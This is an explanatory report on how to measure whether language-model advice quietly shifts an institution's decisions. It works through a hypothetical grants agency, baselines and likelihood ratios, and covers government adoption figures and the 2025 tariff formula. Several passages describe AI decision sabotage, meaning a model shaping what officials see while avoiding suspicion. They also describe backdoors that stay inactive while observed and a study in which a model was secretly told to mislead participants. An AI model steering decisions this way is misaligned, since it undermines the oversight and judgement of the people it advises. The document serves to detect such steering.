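# Detecting whether AI advice is steering an institution's decisions when no one knows what would have been decided without it

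## How an AI system comes to shape what an institution decides

Governments and companies base many decisions on written documents, such as which applicant receives a grant, which supplier wins a contract and which complaint an inspector opens first. Their staff increasingly prepare these decisions with large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which read and write ordinary text. A model can find the relevant files, summarize them, list the options and suggest one, but a person still reads the result and signs the decision.

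Suppose a model's advice leans slightly, but always in the same direction. Each suggestion may hold up when someone examines it, yet over a year the institution funds, buys or investigates differently than it would have without the model. Nobody can measure this difference directly, because the decisions the institution would have made without the model don't exist. Detecting the lean requires a substitute for them, drawn from old records, other models, altered cases or the decisions of people working without AI, and any of these can mislead.

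### How widely governments use language models

The US Department of Defense's GenAI.mil platform gives military and civilian staff access to chatbots from several companies. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), more than 1.7 million people had used it by the end of August, nine months after its launch, in a department of more than 3 million. In late September, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a higher figure from a senior official. Staff use the platform for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. One Army corps used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise. This took nine writers six weeks, and would traditionally take a much larger staff six to nine months.

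Japan has adopted generative AI (systems that produce text or images) ministry by ministry. By the end of 2025, all of its ministries had begun to use it, and 18 of 25 had opened it to their whole organisation, according to the Digital Agency's *令和７年度第３回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026). Since May 2026, a common platform, Gennai, has been open to about 180,000 officials. The agency's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026) lists Gennai's tools, which include one that sorts public comments on draft rules, which can arrive by the thousand, and one that looks up subsidy schemes.

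Surveys give a rougher picture. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports from Gallup polling that 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17% in mid-2023, and that 21% used it daily or several times a week. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) reports that more than 70% of 3,335 public servants in ten countries used AI, based on a Google-sponsored survey. The firm Penta Group came closer to the decisions themselves by asking 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff what informs their view of a topic. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% named AI, up from 17% a year earlier.

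Official registers are of limited help. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the US government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. The inventory covers AI of every kind, including image recognition, and leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 32 uses of generative AI at eleven agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024, but these figures are now old.

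The change in the inventory's definitions matters more here than its totals. In 2024, agencies had to flag systems bearing on rights or safety that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The 2025 version asks them to flag systems that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) explains. If an official decides from a summary written by a model, the model may well influence the decision, yet the agency can still say in good faith that the summary was not the principal basis. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded from 2024 to 2025. For more than half of them, the agency's stated reason was that the AI output was not the principal basis for a decision.

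Some AI use does not appear in any register. Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, describes staff who use chatbots without going through any approval process. When the city of Boston surveyed its employees, about six in ten had tried generative AI and one in four used it regularly at work.

All these figures count people or systems rather than decisions. The Gallup total counts someone who polishes an email with a chatbot once a quarter the same way as an analyst who has one summarise every file. It is clear enough that language models are now used in much ordinary government work, but nobody has counted how many decisions their output has touched.

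### One application on its way through an agency

A hypothetical agency decides 10,000 grant applications a year. An AI system prepares each file, and a grants officer makes the decision. One file is from a town library that wants money for evening classes for adults.

The system first retrieves documents from the agency's archive. A few hundred pages there bear on the library and on projects like this one, and the system passes on the ten documents that score highest for relevance. A favourable evaluation of similar classes in another town comes ninth. A note that the library filed its last accounts four months late comes twelfth, so the officer never learns of it. Japan's Digital Agency plans a comparable tool for Gennai that searches past decision files and presents similar cases.

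Next the system condenses sixty pages into a one-page summary. The summary includes the enrollment figure for the library's previous course, 120 people, but omits that half of them had stopped coming by the sixth week.

The summary also has to include a question for the officer, and its wording determines the standard the library's application must meet. "Does this project serve the aims of the fund?" is a fair question, but it more or less invites a yes. "Is this among the best uses of the money left this quarter?" is also fair, and it leads the officer to look at rival applications.

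The options appear below the question: pay the full amount, pay half, or refuse. An experienced officer might have thought of paying for one term as a trial, but that is not on the list. The recommendation to pay in full comes last, with three sentences of reasons.

The officer reads the page carefully and agrees with its recommendation. Of the five points at which the system acted (retrieval, summary, framing, options, recommendation), only the recommendation looks like advice. An officer who distrusts it and makes up her own mind still works from ten documents she did not choose, a page she did not write and a list of three options. A rule that a human must make the final decision therefore guards mainly against the recommendation's influence, and much less against the influence of the other four.

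Nothing in this file is improper, and one generous summary doesn't establish a pattern, but a habit of writing them would be a problem. *Steering* is a consistent push by an AI system on an institution's decisions in one direction, intended or not. *Drift* is the resulting change in the overall pattern of decisions over time. A *defensible recommendation* is one that a competent reviewer who sees only that case would accept as reasonable, such as the advice to fund the library. The *counterfactual decision* is the one the agency would have made in the same case without the AI's advice, or with different advice.

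The agency approves 53% of applications with the AI and would have approved 50% without it, a difference of 300 grants a year. The agency cannot calculate this difference from its own records, which contain only the 53%. The difference alone does not show that anything went wrong, since the system may be finding merit that tired officers used to miss.

### Where a lean could come from

Most leans, if they exist, probably arise by accident during training. A model learns from large amounts of text and then from people's ratings of its answers, and it can pick up preferences that nobody chose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, gives a small example. In automated tests, its Claude models tend to show a more positive view of Anthropic and its leadership than of rival developers, though the company calls this observation anecdotal. At the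 grants agency, the equivalent might be a preference for polished prose, which would favour applicants who can afford a professional writer.

Somebody could also plant a preference on purpose. A developer could train it in, or an outsider could tamper with the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when triggered, with the model behaving normally until then. Anthropic has seen no successful attack of this kind on its models and thinks one is unlikely to succeed. It also says that it sees little of how governments use the models, which makes realistic testing for backdoors harder.

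A more ordinary source of influence is an instruction from whoever deploys the system. Organisations routinely give a model standing instructions that the people who use it may never read. The US House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the tool came with a built-in guardrail that makes it refuse political requests. That restriction is known and has an obvious purpose. But a contractor who sets up a grants system might write "prefer projects that can start this year", think it common sense, and bias the system's advice on thousands of applications against applicants who still need a building permit.

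Finally, the model might have an aim of its own. Anthropic uses the term *decision sabotage* for when a model furthers its own interests by shaping the information that reaches important decision-makers. The company does not believe that Claude Opus 4.6, the model it examined, has such aims. A model would also need some skill to succeed, since it would have to choose what to show many officials over many interactions without attracting attention.

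The four origins can mix, and a real lean may not trace clearly to any one of them. The origin matters a great deal for blame and repair, because an agency can delete a bad instruction in an afternoon but cannot retrain a model it rents. Some governments want to look for leans before they know where the leans come from. In the 2026 fiscal year, Japan plans to have its Digital Agency run several models on Gennai and examine them for bias toward particular values, among other things.

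### Why a small lean might matter

At the agency, 300 grants are at stake. The larger worry is that many institutions will each shift a little at the same time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people's interests for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need human labour and thought to run, so human preferences influence thousands of routine choices without anyone campaigning for them. If AI takes over that routine work, the second influence fades, and open control becomes harder to exercise as well. The argument does not assume a plot or a sudden jump in what AI can do, and each replacement can make sense to the office that makes it.

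Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns whole societies, and a good deal would have to go wrong before people lost all ability to influence outcomes, as they fear. They call for attempts to estimate the degree of disempowerment, which would require measuring how AI advice affects decisions, one institution at a time.

Anthropic considers the case of a single model in a single government. It lists decision sabotage within major governments as one of eight pathways by which its models could contribute to catastrophe. It attributes most of the sabotage risk outside AI developers to governments, but rates that risk overall as "very low but not negligible".

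The measurement is worth making even if neither fear is right. A public agency would presumably want to know if it had changed its approval rate by three points without deciding to.

### Two decisions for every case, and only one of them seen

Statisticians say that each application has two *potential outcomes*: the decision the agency makes with the AI and the decision it would make without it. The agency doesn't know the second. If Y(1) is the decision with the AI and Y(0) is the decision without it, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, then the effect of the AI on the library's application is Y(1) − Y(0). This equals 1 if the AI turned a refusal into an approval, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if the officer would have decided the same way without it.

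The library received its grant, so Y(1), the outcome with the AI, is 1. Y(0), the outcome without it, is missing and cannot be recovered. The officer cannot decide afresh because she has already read the summary. A colleague could review the file without the AI, but a different person on a different day might decide differently for reasons unrelated to the AI. For any one case, we can observe the outcome under only one condition. Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in his 1986 article *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

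Holland's statistical solution was to use averages instead of single cases. Over the 10,000 applications, the average of Y(1) is 0.53 and the average of Y(0) is 0.50, so the average effect is 0.03. Other cases can sometimes supply an average, if there are good reasons to think they are comparable. The *baseline* is whatever supplies the missing 0.50, and most of the difficulty is in finding a trustworthy one.

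Even a perfect baseline would leave something hidden. Here are two versions of the agency's year, both with 5,300 approvals with the AI and 5,000 without:

| What happens to the application | Applications, version A | Applications, version B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with or without the AI | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Approved only with the AI | 300 | 800 |
| Approved only without the AI | 0 | 500 |
| Refused with or without the AI | 4,700 | 4,200 |

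In version A the AI changed 300 decisions, all toward approval. In version B it changed 1,300, and 500 applicants lost a grant they would otherwise have received. The two approval rates are the same in both versions, so the agency cannot tell from the rates alone which version occurred. In principle, the rates are compatible with anywhere from 300 to 9,700 changed decisions.

The arithmetic, and the quantity the agency has to estimate, are the same whatever caused the lean. A taste for polished prose, a planted preference, a contractor's careless instruction and a scheming model would leave the same record if they produced the same 10,000 files, and in each case Y(0) would be missing for every application the AI had touched. The cause can affect how far to trust a particular test, because a backdoor might stay inactive under observation.

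## Why each recommendation can be defended while the total shifts

A lean in an AI system's advice can stay hidden for two reasons. A single decision gives almost no evidence of a lean, because competent people disagree about close cases anyway. An agency can overcome that by collecting thousands of decisions, but even those don't show how often it would have approved applications without the AI.

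### How often competent people disagree

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much a verdict depends on who gives it. In 2021 its organisers picked 10% of the submitted papers at random and sent each one to two separate committees, without telling either committee about the other. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analyse the 882 papers that were still under consideration when the first reviews came out. The committees reached opposite verdicts on 203 of them, or 23.0%. They accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, and accepting papers at random at that rate would have led them to disagree on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

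Many of these were close calls. The organisers asked the senior reviewers of the split papers what they thought of the other committee's verdict, and got answers about 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the reviewer stood by the original verdict, and in only 7% did the reviewer think the other committee had been right. Even when both committees were unanimous, they sometimes disagreed with each other, reaching opposite verdicts on 24 such papers.

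The conference had run a similar experiment in 2014, which Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. As programme chairs, they chose about 170 of 1,678 submissions for double review and randomly split the reviewers into two groups. The result was much the same, with the groups disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), according to Beygelzimer and colleagues.

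The 2021 figure may be somewhat skewed because some authors wrote a careful reply to the committee that liked their paper and neglected the other one. Conference papers also differ from grant applications. A fund with tight eligibility rules would probably see less disagreement, and one that rewards "promising" projects might see more. But the experiments show that two competent committees can reach opposite decisions on the same document without AI or bad faith.

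### How much room that leaves for a lean

If two officers at the grants agency each approved half of all applications by tossing a coin, they would disagree on 50% of them. The 2021 committees disagreed about 35% less often than they would have by chance, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found the same margin when they recalculated the results for a higher acceptance rate. If that margin also holds for the agency's officers, two of them working separately would disagree on roughly 32.5% of applications, or about 3,250 a year.

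Now suppose, for simplicity, that every application is either a clear approval, a clear refusal or a toss-up that half of all competent officers would approve. Two officers disagree on half of the toss-ups, so 3,250 disagreements imply 6,500 toss-ups. The remaining 3,500 applications are clear, say 1,750 approvals and 1,750 refusals. Without the AI, the officers approve 1,750 clear cases and 3,250 toss-ups, for a total of 5,000, as in the original example.

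To reach 5,300, the AI only has to tip 300 more toss-ups toward approval, which would raise the share of toss-ups that officers approve from 50% to 54.6%. It can leave all 3,500 clear cases alone and never has to recommend a grant that a competent officer would find unreasonable. The library's evening classes could easily be one of the 300, since there is an honest case for either paying or refusing.

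The total could shift by much more than three points while every recommendation remained defensible. A system that tipped every toss-up toward approval would push the agency to 8,250 grants a year, and one that tipped them all toward refusal would bring it down to 1,750. Real applications don't sort into three neat groups, and somebody would surely notice if the approval rate jumped to 82.5%. Even so, requiring every recommendation to be reasonable limits the total only very loosely.

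In this simplified agency, having a second officer review a sample of decisions and counting how often she disagrees would not detect the AI's lean. She would disagree with half of the decisions on toss-ups whichever way they went, so if she reviewed the whole year's decisions, she would disagree 3,250 times with or without the lean. The lean would change only the direction of her disagreements, so that she would refuse what the agency approved more often than she would approve what it refused. Even that difference would shrink if she read the AI's summary first.

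Reviewing single cases is still worthwhile because it can catch a fabricated figure, a breach of the rules or a recommendation that no competent officer would support. However, none of these problems appear when the AI leans one way only in cases that could reasonably be decided either way.

### What one decision is worth as evidence

We can calculate exactly how little we learn from a single case. Suppose for now that the agency knows its officers would approve 50% of applications without the AI. Either the AI has no effect and the rate is still 50%, or the AI has raised it to 53%. The library's approval is 0.53 / 0.50 = 1.06 times as probable if the rate is 53%, a factor statisticians call a *likelihood ratio*. A refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.47 / 0.50 = 0.94, so it counts slightly against the lean. Someone who thought the lean was 50% likely should raise that to 51.5% after hearing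 about the library's grant.

The ratios of separate cases multiply, provided that the cases are independent of each other. It is easier to take logarithms and add. The natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio measures evidence in *nats*, and one nat corresponds to a ratio of about 2.72. An approval adds 0.0583 nats in favour of the lean and a refusal subtracts 0.0619. If the true rate is 53%, the average case therefore contributes

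0.53 × 0.0583 − 0.47 × 0.0619 ≈ 0.0018 nats.

Suppose the agency wants a likelihood ratio of 20, which would take someone from even odds to about 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, so at 0.0018 nats per case, the agency needs about 1,660 cases. It decides that many in two months. An officer who handles 200 applications a year would need more than eight years, which is one reason the people closest to the decisions would have trouble noticing a lean.

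The evidence per case shrinks roughly with the square of the lean, so small leans are disproportionately hard to see:

| Approval rate with the AI (50% without it) | Average evidence per case, in nats | Cases for a likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | about 15,000 |
| 53% | 0.0018 | about 1,660 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | about 600 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | about 150 |

These case counts are averages, and results vary widely by chance. If the rate really is 53%, a batch of 1,660 decisions will fall short of a ratio of 20 about half the time, and roughly one batch in nine will favour the hypothesis that there is no lean. An experiment needs more cases than this to detect the effect reliably.

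A reviewer who sees the whole file can detect the lean a little more easily by setting the clear cases aside and looking only at the toss-ups, where the lean affects decisions. In the simplified agency, the AI raises approvals among toss-ups from 50% to 54.6%. Each toss-up then provides only about 0.0043 nats of evidence, which is almost none, but 700 of them provide as much as 1,660 mixed cases.

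A single case provides little evidence, but the agency can add up many cases. After a full year with 5,300 approvals out of 10,000, it would have 18 nats of evidence in favour of a 53% approval rate over 50%, a likelihood ratio of about 66 million. That figure depends entirely on the calculation's starting assumption that the agency knows the 50% baseline.

### Why more decisions do not reveal the steering

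The agency doesn't know the 50%. The one number in its records is the sum of two others:

approval rate with the AI = baseline rate + steering.

Here the steering is the AI's average effect in percentage points. An observed rate of 53% is compatible with any pair of values that adds up to 53. Four of them are:

| Baseline rate | Steering | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | +8 points | 53% |
| 50% | +3 points | 53% |
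| 53% | none | 53% |
| 56% | −3 points | 53% |

In the last row, the AI makes the agency stricter. The agency can't tell from its own records which way the AI is steering its decisions, let alone by how much.

In both the second and third rows, the agency has a 0.53 chance of approving an application. An approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.53 / 0.53 = 1, and a refusal has a ratio of 0.47 / 0.47 = 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so each case provides 0 nats of evidence about which of the two rows is true, and 10,000 cases together also provide 0.

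Statisticians call this a failure of *identification*. A quantity is identified if enough data would let us determine it, as with the agency's approval rate with the AI. One year of 10,000 decisions fixes that rate to within about one percentage point either way, and a century of records, or a million decisions, would fix it to within a tenth of a point. The steering is not identified because the baseline could in principle lie anywhere from 0% to 100%. The records therefore allow any steering from +53 points to −47, and another century of them would not narrow that range.

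More detailed records of the same kind don't help. If the agency splits its applications into 20 groups by region and type of project, it has 20 observed rates. But each group has its own unknown baseline and unknown amount of steering, so there are 40 unknowns and 20 equations. If the AI recommends approval far more often for libraries than for sports clubs, that may be because libraries send in better projects.

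The agency could also check how often officers follow the AI, but that wouldn't show how many decisions the AI changed. If officers follow it in 95% of cases, they may be deferring to it, and it might be responsible for a great many decisions. But the system may instead have become good at predicting what officers would decide anyway, in which case it might be responsible for almost none. A low figure wouldn't show that the AI has little influence, since an officer can reject its recommendation and still rely on the documents it chose.

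The agency need not take a steering effect of 40 points seriously, because its staff know something about the applications they used to receive and how they treated them. They can use that knowledge to estimate the baseline, but only roughly. If they are confident that it is 50%, give or take 5 points, then the steering effect is 3 points, give or take 5, and the AI may be pushing decisions in either direction or having no effect. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the baseline, so a hundred times as many AI-assisted decisions would barely reduce it. A better estimate of the baseline would reduce it, but that estimate has to come from outside the AI-assisted record.

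A missing baseline is easy to confuse with a shortage of data because both leave an agency unsure, but they call for different responses. An agency that is short of data should wait for more or pool its files with other agencies. If it has no baseline, waiting will only give it a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### An experiment with a known right answer

Researchers can get around the missing baseline by setting the task themselves. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early experiment on what the company then called human decision sabotage. Participants made fictional business decisions based on more material than they could absorb without an AI model's help. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to lead participants to a wrong decision without arousing suspicion. Some versions pushed harder than others, and a control version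 did not try to influence anyone. The researchers counted how often participants reached the correct decision and asked them how suspicious they found the model.

Participants who worked with the most aggressive version made the correct decision less often and became more suspicious that the model was trying to influence them. Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on decisions with the subtler versions. Many participants noticed the sabotage or discovered it when they checked the model's work. Others accepted the advice without apparent doubt, and Anthropic concluded that apathy or too much trust might explain the wrong decisions just as well as any skill the model had.

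Only the noticeable version had a measurable effect, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the experiment was small and would usually miss a shift of a few percentage points. The subtle versions may have had no effect, or they may have moved one decision in thirty, as the AI does at the grants agency.

Steering was also easier to detect in the researchers' task than it is in the agency's work. Each decision in the task had a correct answer, so a participant who checked the model's claims against the material could find something wrong. An officer who checks the summary of the library's application will find that every statement is true, including that 120 people enrolled and that the other town's classes went well. Either choice would also have been reasonable. The researchers also had a baseline that the agency lacks, a control group that showed how people decide when the model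 isn't pushing them.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic ran its demonstrations on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which several generations of models have since replaced, and called the setting artificial. The experiment's design was useful because it measured the effect on decisions separately from the decision-makers' suspicion, and a subtle bias in the advice would show up only in the decisions.

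### The tariff formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from most of the world. The Office of the US Trade Representative published a formula for the rates that contained several Greek letters, two of which cancel each other out. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explains that this leaves the US trade deficit with a country divided by US imports from that country. The announced rates were half of that ratio, with a minimum of 10%. If the United States bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the deficit would be $60 billion, the ratio 60% and the tariff 30%.

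Within a day, people noticed that chatbots propose much the same formula. Axios asked ChatGPT how best to set a tariff that brings the trade balance with another country to zero, and got this formula, along with a warning that such tariffs would probably damage the economy. According to Fortune (2025), The Verge reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave users a version of it when asked for an easy way to fix trade deficits. The Verge got similar results in its own test, Fortune said. Fortune's best guess was that the White House had used AI as a shortcut.

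Officials gave several other accounts of where the tariffs came from. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited government economists who had studied the subject for years, and CBS News' *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs* reports his denial that AI had any part in the list. *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, collects conflicting accounts. The White House first credited the Council of Economic Advisers. The council's chairman then said someone else in the administration had suggested the formula, and the director of the National Economic Council pointed to the Trade Representative.

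Reporting from inside the administration gives the tariff formula a possible origin that doesn't involve AI. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) describes aides from several agencies spending weeks preparing options, some much more sophisticated than the simple formula Trump himself chose. The newspaper could not establish who had proposed the formula, but noted that it resembled a method his trade adviser, Peter Navarro, had published during Trump's first term. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025) reports that Navarro had urged either a flat 25% tariff or a formula based on trade deficits. According to Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*, a 2026 book by the New York Times correspondents Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan says that Trump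 and Navarro worked out the rates together shortly before the announcement.

The resemblance between the formula and the chatbots' answers has innocent explanations too. *An economic perspective on the 'reciprocal tariffs'* (Grossman and Sykes, 2026) reconstructs the question that the Trade Representative set out to answer, which was how much tariffs on a country would have to rise to shrink imports from it until trade balanced. Under a few crude assumptions, the answer is the deficit divided by imports. Axios put almost the same question to ChatGPT. A person and a chatbot who start from the same question and make the same simplifications should arrive at the same formula independently. Gizmodo adds that chatbots tend to repeat what people often post online, so both could also have drawn on a common source.

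The less likely the resemblance would be without a chatbot, the stronger the evidence that officials used one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an administration that consulted a chatbot would have arrived at this formula 90% of the time, and that one with Navarro advising it and no chatbot would have done so 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would move someone from even odds to 60%. That is far more than one grant approval reveals about the agency's AI, but it is nowhere near proof, and a different guess about Navarro would change it. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, concludes that the chatbots' answers seem to have ended up in policy, but calls the example "admittedly unprovable".

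Better records might settle whether an official used a chatbot, although governments don't always keep them or agree on what counts. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used any in his capacity as minister.

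Even if a complete log surfaced showing that an aide had copied the tariff formula from ChatGPT, it would establish where the text came from but not whether the tariffs would have been different otherwise. Navarro was already arguing for a formula based on deficits, and Trump could plausibly have chosen his version. If no simple formula had been available, Trump could also plausibly have picked one of the more careful options that the agencies had prepared.

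The tariffs received unusually close scrutiny. AEI argued that an error in the formula had made them up to four times too large, which a White House official disputed. Grossman and Sykes found fault with each step of the reasoning behind them. *US Supreme Court strikes down Trump's sweeping global tariffs* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Court struck them down by six votes to three in February 2026. Grossman and Sykes explain that the deciding question was whether an emergency powers law allowed the president to impose them. Critics can judge whether the decision was sound or lawful by examining the decision itself, but they can't learn from it what the president would have decided without a chatbot, if anyone used one. The grants agency can at least look for an average over thousands of similar applications, whereas the tariff order was a single decision with no similar ones to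 average.

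## Choosing what the decisions are compared with

Before the grants agency can measure any steering, it has to decide what to compare its 53% approval rate with. "What would we have decided otherwise?" is at least five questions, because "otherwise" could mean without any AI, with a different AI, with the same AI and a slightly altered file, as we did in earlier years, or correctly.

The measured effect of an AI system can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose officers would approve 50% of this year's applications working alone, 52% with advice from a rival company's model, and 53% with advice from the agency's system. The agency's system then adds three percentage points compared with no AI and one point compared with the rival. An agency deciding whether to use AI at all needs the first figure, and an agency choosing between suppliers needs the second.

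| Comparison | What it measures | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | The whole effect of the AI on decisions | People without the AI decide as they would have if the agency had never adopted it | Whether the effect is good or bad |
| A different AI | How much the choice of model matters | The other model doesn't lean the same way | Any lean the two models have in common |
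| The same AI with an irrelevant fact changed | Whether that fact affects the advice | The fact really is irrelevant | Leans that depend on facts nobody thought to change |
| Past practice | How far decisions have moved since adoption | Nothing else moved them, or the agency can correct for what did | Faults that the old practice already had |
| The right decision | Whether decisions became better or worse | Somebody can tell which decision was right | A lean among cases that could reasonably go either way |

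Comparing decisions made with and without the AI comes closest to measuring what most people mean by steering. This usually requires a *holdout*, a randomly chosen share of cases that people decide without the AI, but few agencies set one up in advance. Most will start with their old records or the results of their decisions.

An auditor should choose the comparison before calculating anything, because several baselines may be defensible, and an auditor who has seen the result from each can pick the most comfortable one. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, tells evaluators to describe their comparison group clearly, whichever method they use. One of its hypothetical case studies is an AI system that helps check grant applications.

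### A changed decision need not be a worse one

The causal question of whether the AI changed the agency's decisions is separate from the normative question of whether it made them worse. Answering the second question requires a standard for good decisions. Useful advice also changes decisions, so the 300 extra grants could be a gain or a loss.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, addressed both questions. The judge decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signature or must deposit cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses hearings in which the judge received a risk score and a recommendation in a random selection of cases. The recommendation came from a fixed formula rather than a language model. The judge's decision matched the formula's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it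 and in 75.5% when the judge had. This 5.6-point difference has a standard error of 2.0 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The recommendations therefore influenced the judge, but the judge's error rate stayed the same.

An overall rate can also hide influence. In the trial, the judge demanded cash bail in 25.2% of hearings without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. But the recommendation raised the bail rate from 43.3% to 51.6% where the formula favoured bail, and lowered it from 14.9% to 11.4% where the formula favoured release. These opposite effects nearly cancelled out. With about 950 hearings in each group, the trial could also have missed a net shift as large as the agency's three points.

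### Comparing this year with earlier years

The simplest baseline is the last year before the AI was adopted. Suppose the agency approved 47%, 48% and 49% of applications in the three years before adoption, and the approval rate has since risen to 53%. A before-and-after comparison then estimates the steering effect at four percentage points. This assumes that without the AI, the rate would have stayed at 49%.

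However, the rate had been rising by a point a year and might have kept rising. Extending that trend gives a baseline of 50% and a steering effect of three points. But the trend could also have levelled off or reversed for reasons unrelated to AI. Even if it was a straight line, chance variation in the three earlier rates makes the projected 50% uncertain by about 1.5 points either way.

An extrapolated trend can work very well under the right conditions. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, readers noticed the word "delve" appearing more often in scientific papers. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how many abstracts had passed through a language model. They couldn't observe what scientists would have written without one, so they borrowed a method from studies of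 the COVID pandemic, which estimated excess deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

They took 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated the share of each year's abstracts in which each word appeared. For 2024, they projected an expected share from 2021 and 2022:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021).

If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, the researchers assumed its frequency would not change further. They left out 2023 because language models might already have affected it. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had been processed by a language model.

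Combining words raised that minimum. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

They also ran the same calculation on every year from 2013 to 2023, a step an agency should copy first. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point. The first large excesses came with the pandemic, in words such as "lockdown". Because the method found large excesses only when something unusual was happening, its result for 2024 is much more credible. If the grants agency has ten years of records, it can likewise predict each year before the AI from the years preceding it. If those predictions were typically off by three points, a three-point surprise after adoption is weak evidence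 that the AI changed decisions.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) later improved the method in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of sampled abstracts, against an expected 33%, a gap of 17 points. A model could have added the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so at least 17/67, or 25%, of the abstracts must have had a model's help. Using many words together, they estimate that 89% of full papers showed signs of it by the end of 2025.

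### Why approval rates are harder to project

A change is easier to detect in word counts than in grant decisions. Kobak and colleagues had more than a million abstracts a year and hundreds of marker words, whereas the agency has 10,000 decisions and one approval rate. The change in word counts was also larger, since "delves" became 28 times as common as expected and the agency's approvals rose by a factor of 1.06.

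More importantly, very little apart from language models could have made hundreds of style words, such as "delves", jump at the same time in biologists' writing. Approval rates, by contrast, depend on how much money the fund has, what the minister wants and who applies. A grant that the AI tipped toward approval also looks like any other grant, whereas the words a model overuses are evidence that it was used.

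Applicants can use language models too, so the applications themselves may be changing. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, looked for wording that suggests language model use in 221,425 abstracts of grants funded by three large US and British agencies. Without the unsuccessful proposals, these abstracts can't show whether the new style helps applicants. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained confidential proposals from two large US universities, including rejected ones. Signs of language model use rose sharply from 2023. At the National Institutes of Health, proposals with high use were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use, even when the same researcher had written both. There was no significant difference at the National Science Foundation. These are correlations, and a researcher might use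 a chatbot more on the proposals she works hardest on.

Suppose the grants agency's officers used to approve 60% of well-written applications and 40% of the rest. Last year 45% of applications were well written, which gives the overall rate of 49%:

0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 40% = 49%.

This year, thanks to chatbots, 80% are well written. If officers without the AI had kept to their old habits, they would have approved

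0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 40% = 56%.

The agency's AI has lowered approvals by three points relative to that baseline. Adjusting for *case mix*, the proportions of different kinds of application, has reversed the direction in which the AI appears to steer decisions.

The adjustment could easily be wrong. Good writing used to suggest a careful applicant, but officers might have stopped being impressed by it once everybody wrote well. Results differed between the two US agencies, so reviewers may not respond to polished proposals in any fixed way. Applicants might also have changed their applications because the agency had adopted an AI, for example after hearing that it favors projects that can start quickly. In that case, the change in case mix is partly an effect of the AI, and correcting for it removes some of the influence the agency wanted to measure.

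### Introducing the AI in stages

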